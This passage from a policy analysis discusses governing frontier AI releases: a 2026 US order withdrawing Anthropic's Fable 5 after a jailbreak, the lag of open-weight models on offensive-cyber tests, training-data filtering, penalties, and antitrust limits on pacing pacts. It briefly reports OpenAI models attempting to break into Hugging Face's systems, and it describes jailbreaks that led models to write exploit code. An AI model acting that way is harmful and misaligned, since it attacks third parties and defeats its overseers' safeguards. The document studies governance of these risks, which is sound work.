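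Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published a few days later, describes how Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

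Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

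On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not cover Mythos Preview or Anthropic's other models.

### How an export rule stopped everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad, including technical information as well as goods. The rules also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law counts this as an export to France, which lawyers call a deemed export.

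The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access the two models. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the safeguards.

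The order allowed Americans and permanent residents to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they used them. It could guess which country a connection came from, but the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig noted that companies also build Claude into their own tools, so requests can come indirectly from employees and contractors of any nationality. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could comply only by shutting out everyone.

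The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a rule about releasing technology is a poor fit for access to Fable 5, because users never receive the model's weights. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

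Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence that names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country, including Canadian users of Fable 5.

The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology, since competitors can imitate the model by distillation. Rozenshtein added that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled information. He thought the government's authority was at least plausible but found the facts murky. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, a week before the government lifted it.

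### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for about 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change also led to more refusals for users. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter, mentions complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming.

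Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and lend staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are firmer than anything in the Bletchley statement, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for the government's approval, and it set no minimum period for the tests.

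Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable 5 was in "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic gave the impression that less had needed fixing. It said government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic still offers a public model with safeguards and a separate model with restricted access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing membership with a three-tier access programme that security professionals can apply to join.

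### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a government request to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 June, announced the limited release and said that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that there were around 20 partner organisations, all approved by the government. The wider release followed in July.

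OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a broad release within weeks.

An executive order of 2 June gave the request some basis. It lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners. But when OpenAI was deciding whether to volunteer, only two weeks had passed since the government forced its closest competitor to withdraw two models. OpenAI could legally have refused, though refusing had become much riskier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore went a little far in arguing that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model, whatever the law said.

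### Control, or an arbitrary order

The June order is the strongest evidence in these cases that a release can be reversed. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to what it said were hundreds of millions of customers, and it withdrew the model within hours. The government then got a new safeguard and a set of promises in under three weeks. None of the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 had produced anything comparable. The order could work because Anthropic had never given out the model's weights.

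The first argument that the order was arbitrary concerns how the government made it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision came from the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

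Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. The company argued that a power to block releases should come from a law with a fair and transparent process. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. AISI found a much broader jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and the American government did not act, which supports that warning.

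The government's treatment of the two companies is easiest to compare model by model.

| Model | Who could use it | What had raised concern | What the American government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone, with safeguards | Amazon's narrow jailbreak | Restricted it by order |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | Same underlying model, fewer safeguards | Restricted it by the same order |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | AISI's universal jailbreak | Issued no order |
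| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Hacking scores close to those of Mythos 5 | Issued no order |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations at first | Stronger hacking abilities than GPT-5.5 | Asked for a limited preview |

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, while Anthropic's models were still under the controls. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Those scores don't prove that the two were equally dangerous, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to its ceiling, where it can no longer separate strong models. Who had access can't account for the difference in treatment either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both limited these models to users they had vetted.

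The government never explained publicly why similar evidence about OpenAI's models did not lead to a similar order. Politics may be part of the reason. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to provide a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Reports also blamed personal clashes between the company and the administration. None of this proves bad faith, since Amazon's report was real and Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw the model.

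The shutdown also hurt people it was meant to protect. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that it took a tool away from cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

At the July hearing, the Democrat Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process.

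## Open-weight models from developers outside the restraint

The American government could stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company and kept the weights on its own servers. It had no such power over Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than five months after the order. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro attacked simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5. Moonshot is not known to have promised to withhold such a model. When some developers restrain themselves and others don't, the restraint delays the spread of these capabilities, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts.

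### How AISI measures the lag

AISI gives open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests, finds the closed model that did about as well as a given open one, and counts the months between their release dates. It first published an estimate in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest, while the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

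The other tests used simulated networks. One was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had produced an estimate of six to ten months.

An open model can trail the best closed models by more than seven months. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated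 them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, although each would be less likely to succeed.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who can already use the best closed models to prepare. As a rough illustration, suppose that the owners of important software fix half of their remaining flaws every three months. About 40% of the flaws would be left after four months, 20% after seven, and 10% after ten. If the lag shrank from ten months to four, attackers with an open model would therefore have four times as many unfixed flaws to exploit.

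### Kimi K3 in July

In July, AISI warned that its estimate might not hold. The open models had caught up with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. Nobody knew whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first test. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

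On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The early version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April had finished three times and averaged 22 steps, so three months later open models had only partly caught up. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, similarly found that K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models over long attacks but solved nothing on Irregular's harder set of challenges.

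K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and its licence offers little protection either. According to TechInformed, anyone may use, modify and pass on the model, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement, and large commercial products must carry Moonshot's branding. Those conditions protect Moonshot's income, whereas Meta had at least tried to use LLaMA's licence to limit who received the weights.

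### What Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more careful with its next model, K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 23 October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from its training but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

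Moonshot used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. That version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Moonshot's earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

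Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still improved on K3 by nearly 48 points, about a sixth less than the 57 points it would have gained without the cuts.

Moonshot made that sacrifice under no known obligation, which suggests that developers outside an agreement will not always publish their strongest models. But the standard Moonshot set itself is weak, because the absolute frontier includes closed models that only vetted users can reach. A model can stay behind that frontier and still be far better than anything an anonymous attacker could get before. As closed models improve, a developer that follows this rule can publish increasingly dangerous weights.

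AISI's next test supports this. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports results on three new simulated networks with better defences than AISI's older ones. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. One of the networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software running on every machine. K3.1 Pro took over this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AISI's figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest network.

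Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two is better. The conditions also differed, as *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Each success cost about $42.

AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. The last figure in the table is the time from the launch of Mythos 5 to the day Moonshot published its model's weights.

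| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three newer networks | Nearly 5 months |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before Mythos 5. If K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview, which seems likely, then defenders with early access had just under seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. They had that long only against attackers who couldn't get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

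### Filtering as a restraint that travels with the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards that its developer added. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because removing safeguards can't uncover knowledge that isn't in the weights.

The best evidence for this comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one model, they removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon before training.

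The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A simple program kept every document with fewer than two terms from a specialist word list, which was more than 90% of the total. A small AI classifier then judged the rest, so that ordinary biology articles could stay in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8% to 9% of the text.

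O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects close to biological weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on it. Developers' usual safeguards fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

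This is impressive, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. A state or a large company could use far more. The models were also small, and the questions were only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

A bigger problem is that a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts with the question, as a search tool would, the models used them. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences they tried held up against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

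Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. A model can be good at programming without knowing anything about dangerous viruses, but finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general improvements, and K3.1 Pro's score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed the cyberattack material.

K3.1 Pro is not a fair test of filtering, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a lot of further training. The filtering therefore seems to have come too late to affect what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start.

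A promise to filter out knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious should be fairly easy to keep, because few customers would notice that this knowledge was missing. But many customers want a model that can find flaws in their own software, and a developer that removes this ability may lose them to one that doesn't.

### The case for open weights

Many people in the industry think that publishing weights is good for safety and that developers should do more of it. On 24 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in publishing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Meta, OpenAI and Google signed, but Anthropic is not on the list.

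Their economic argument is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying for the most expensive one. This makes developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete, and spreads the gains from AI more widely. Organisations that run a model themselves also keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier.

On safety, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that independent researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control the most advanced AI, they say, each is a single point of failure.

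Events that summer gave them some support. In June, customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 within hours, which could not have happened if the model had been running on their own machines. In July, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face's systems, and The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend against them. AISI itself notes that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

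The signatories had their own reasons to write, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the American government from limiting open weights after what it had done to Fable 5. As Washington debated a ban on Chinese models, Fortune (2026) asked how sincere the companies were.

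The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights, and should base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". I find this the weakest part of the letter, because a developer can't recall an open model after someone has demonstrated that it causes harm.

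The comparison with open-source software that the signatories rely on is also imperfect. A programmer who spots a mistake in open-source code can correct the line and send everyone the new version. Researchers can learn a lot from a model's weights, but they can't read them like code, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

Landolt and colleagues' calculations support giving defenders a head start. A developer could offer them a hosted version first and publish the weights some months later. This would not satisfy small organisations that no developer has vetted, but it would answer much of the security argument.

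Özcan and colleagues found that developers have no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. They propose levels of openness that depend on how safe a model has proved to be, rather than a ban or unrestricted release. Such a rule would constrain only the most capable open models, and only if their developers accepted it.

### What Chinese developers have signed

Some Chinese developers have accepted rules that affect release. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to make the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including the promise not to deploy a model that it could not make safe enough. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the drafters had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and those companies' absence did not necessarily mean that they weren't interested. MLex (2025) reported in February that more Chinese companies had joined, including MiniMax.

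In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), whose 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the commitments as close to those made in Seoul. They cover risk-management teams, thorough testing of models, security and openness about safety, but do not include a clear promise to withhold a dangerous model.

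These accounts do not name Moonshot. It appears to have decided on its own to make the cuts to K3.1 Pro, and it can reverse that decision with its next model.

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later it published GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking. The release was not necessarily a breach, because the commitments let each company set its own risk thresholds and do not treat open weights differently from a hosted model. A company that publishes weights should arguably set a lower threshold, since it can't add safeguards later.

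The Chinese government may soon impose firmer limits. In October 2026 it proposed rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. AsiaOne reported that the draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, Moonshot will have to meet the government's requirements as well as its own before it publishes its next model.

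## What enforcement would be needed

No company or leaker in these cases is publicly known to have been penalized for releasing a model. A developer that breaks its promise gains sales and loses some goodwill at most. For such promises to hold, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking them, or someone has to be able to stop the release before it happens.

### How large a penalty has to be

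A company that cares only about money will break its promise and release a model if

G > p × F.

Here G is what the company gains by releasing the model now instead of keeping its promise, p is the probability of punishment, and F is the size of the penalty.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so it took in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

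The company would have earned most of this revenue without breaking a promise, so its gain is smaller. Suppose that breaking a promise lets a company of this size sell a new model a quarter early, that the model adds 1% to that quarter's revenue, and that half of the extra revenue is profit. G is then $85 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. For fines to match G, California would have to prove 85 separate violations, or 340 if the company put its chance of punishment at one in four.

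Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like Claude or GPT-5.6) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $17 billion every quarter, or $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

The table shows how likely punishment must be to deter the company, for the gain of $85 million and for one ten times larger.

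| Maximum fine | Gain of $85 million | Gain of $850 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | Certain punishment is not enough | Certain punishment is not enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | Certain punishment is not enough | Certain punishment is not enough |
| EU AI Act: about $2 billion | About 4% | About 42% |

These figures assume that the company commits one violation, expects the maximum fine and has nothing else to lose. If it expected a tenth of the European maximum, the 4% would become 42%, and no probability would deter it from taking the larger gain. The Act also bases the maximum on turnover from the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a company that is growing fast. But a company caught breaking its word may lose customers, staff or government contracts, so the fine doesn't have to be the only deterrent. Still, 3% of a year's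 revenue is only about 11 days of sales, and a company that expected a lasting lead from being first might choose to pay it.

A smaller penalty is enough when developers also have future cooperation to lose. In the release game, a developer earns 3 in each round of mutual restraint, 1 in each round where both release, and 20 by releasing first. In a single round, the expected penalty (p × F) would have to be 17 to bring the 20 down to 3. If the game repeats and the developer values each round at 0.8 times the one before, withholding forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Releasing is worth 20 immediately plus 4 from all the later rounds, in which both release, so an expected penalty of 9 makes the two options equal. Repetition therefore cuts the required penalty by nearly half, as long as the developers expect the race to continue.

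### Who can act, and when

| Instrument | Who can use it | Against whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Whoever signed | Usually after a breach, but a court can sometimes forbid one in advance |
| Law on misleading statements | Regulators, state attorneys general, investors | A company that misdescribed what it does | After the statement |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Large frontier developers | After a violation, from January 2027 |
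| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Mostly after release |
| Liability for harm | People who suffered the harm | The developer or the person who misused the model | After the harm |
| Approval before release | A government agency, if a law creates the power | Developers within its reach | Before release |

If two developers promised each other to withhold a model and one released it, the other would struggle to prove its losses, as Meta would have after the LLaMA leak. They could write a very large fine into their contract, but American courts will enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not if its purpose is to punish. A court order forbidding the release would be more useful, if the other developer found out in time to ask for one. The promises to the White House are weaker than contracts because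 competitors and members of the public could not easily sue over them.

Laws against misleading statements cover promises that aren't contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by saying it tests every model before release when it doesn't. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can order the company to stop. Investors can sue if false statements cost them money, which now matters for Anthropic because its shares trade publicly. But a company can avoid liability under these laws by announcing that it has changed its policy, or by making only vague promises in the first place. The laws are therefore much better at deterring companies from breaking a promise secretly than from dropping it openly.

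New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can comply with such rules and still release a dangerous model.

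The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or order the developer to withdraw it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training computation, so officials may know about a model before its launch. However, developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. American and Chinese companies can avoid the EU's AI Act only by staying out of the European market.

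Liability for harm doesn't require anyone to define a dangerous model beforehand, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth, so the company has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Victims must also show which model caused the harm, and that is very difficult when the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

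In September, American senators were considering both liability and advance approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and to let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. No American agency currently has a general power to approve models before release, and the June order against Fable 5 came three days after its launch.

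### Why timing matters for open weights

A late order can still work against a hosted model, as it did against Fable 5, but it can't recall published weights. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that developers should take this asymmetry into account when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. Governments should too, because they can later allow a release they wrongly delayed but can't undo one they wrongly allowed.

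Penalties imposed after publication can therefore work only by deterring the developer in advance. They might deter a company like Meta, which has a lot of money and a large business in Europe, but they won't do much to stop an anonymous leaker or a foreign developer with no assets the government can seize.

Advance approval delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Wasil and colleagues concede that restricting information can keep it from outsiders who would have found flaws. A sensible compromise would be to require approval only before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and to rely more on the power to recall hosted models. Even then, a government could enforce the rule only against developers within its reach, which is a serious gap while Moonshot is about five months behind.

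### When rivals agree to hold back

Competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement not to release a model. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. If OpenAI and Google agreed to keep a finished model off the market, customers would have fewer products to choose from, even if the companies had good motives.

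On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, alleging antitrust violations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

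*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement and Altman's reply as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

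The obvious weakness in the case is that the public statements set no date, limit on any model or length of delay. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that month, which does not look like a cartel restricting output. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the private talks had produced specific terms, but companies need specific terms to make a promise enforceable.

The plaintiffs want triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows. Suppose ten million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, lost 5% of the value of their subscriptions for six months. Their loss would be $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million. So under current US law, a developer may risk more by agreeing with its competitors to withhold a model than by breaking its own safety framework.

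Safety is a poor defence to such a claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could answer that an agreement on safety tests is different, because each company could still release its model as soon as it passed. An agreement to wait six months regardless of the test results would be harder to defend.

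Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety. Some thought the rule of reason was already enough to distinguish real safety work from a cartel, and one warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that the agencies should give guidance instead. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One contributor wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

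Justice Department guidance would help with the government but wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so the companies have good reason to want an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

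Officials and critics were hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

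Five state legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws wanted the companies to go further. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate together and third parties would verify. The sponsors published the statement on 3 September, about two weeks before the subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. A statement from state legislators gives a company no protection under federal competition law.

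A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its competitors. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a law. Even the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, and Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also accept each company slowing down on its own.

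### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that fears being the only one to hold back can make its promise to withhold conditional on the others withholding too. In the release game, suppose A and B can each sign a binding promise to withhold if the other signs too. If either refuses, both are free to release.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

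Signing can't hurt A. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing instead of 1, and if B refuses, A gets 1 either way. An ordinary promise is unattractive because A might be the only one to withhold, and the condition removes that risk.

The table assumes that the promise is binding. Once both companies have signed, each could still earn more by releasing first, so a conditional promise needs a penalty for breaking it, just as any other promise does. It also needs a clear trigger. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards lacks one, because Anthropic often won't know what those safeguards are. A better condition would name the companies, define what counts as a release, and specify who decides whether a company has broken the agreement.

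A pact among many developers is more likely to take effect if it doesn't require all of them to join. If each of twenty developers has a 5% chance of refusing, a pact that requires all twenty fails about 64% of the time, while one that requires only 18 fails about 8% of the time. But any developers who stay out can release whatever they like, so a lower requirement helps only if they are well behind the others or the aim is just to buy time.

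*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause related work and notify the others, who would pause too. They would all resume once they had suitable safeguards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between the developers, a shared auditor or a law. A shared auditor seems better than a contract alone, because a developer wouldn't have to take a competitor's word that a model was dangerous.

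The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. This is strong support for the principle, but that figure doesn't show how many would still support a pause while a competitor carried on.

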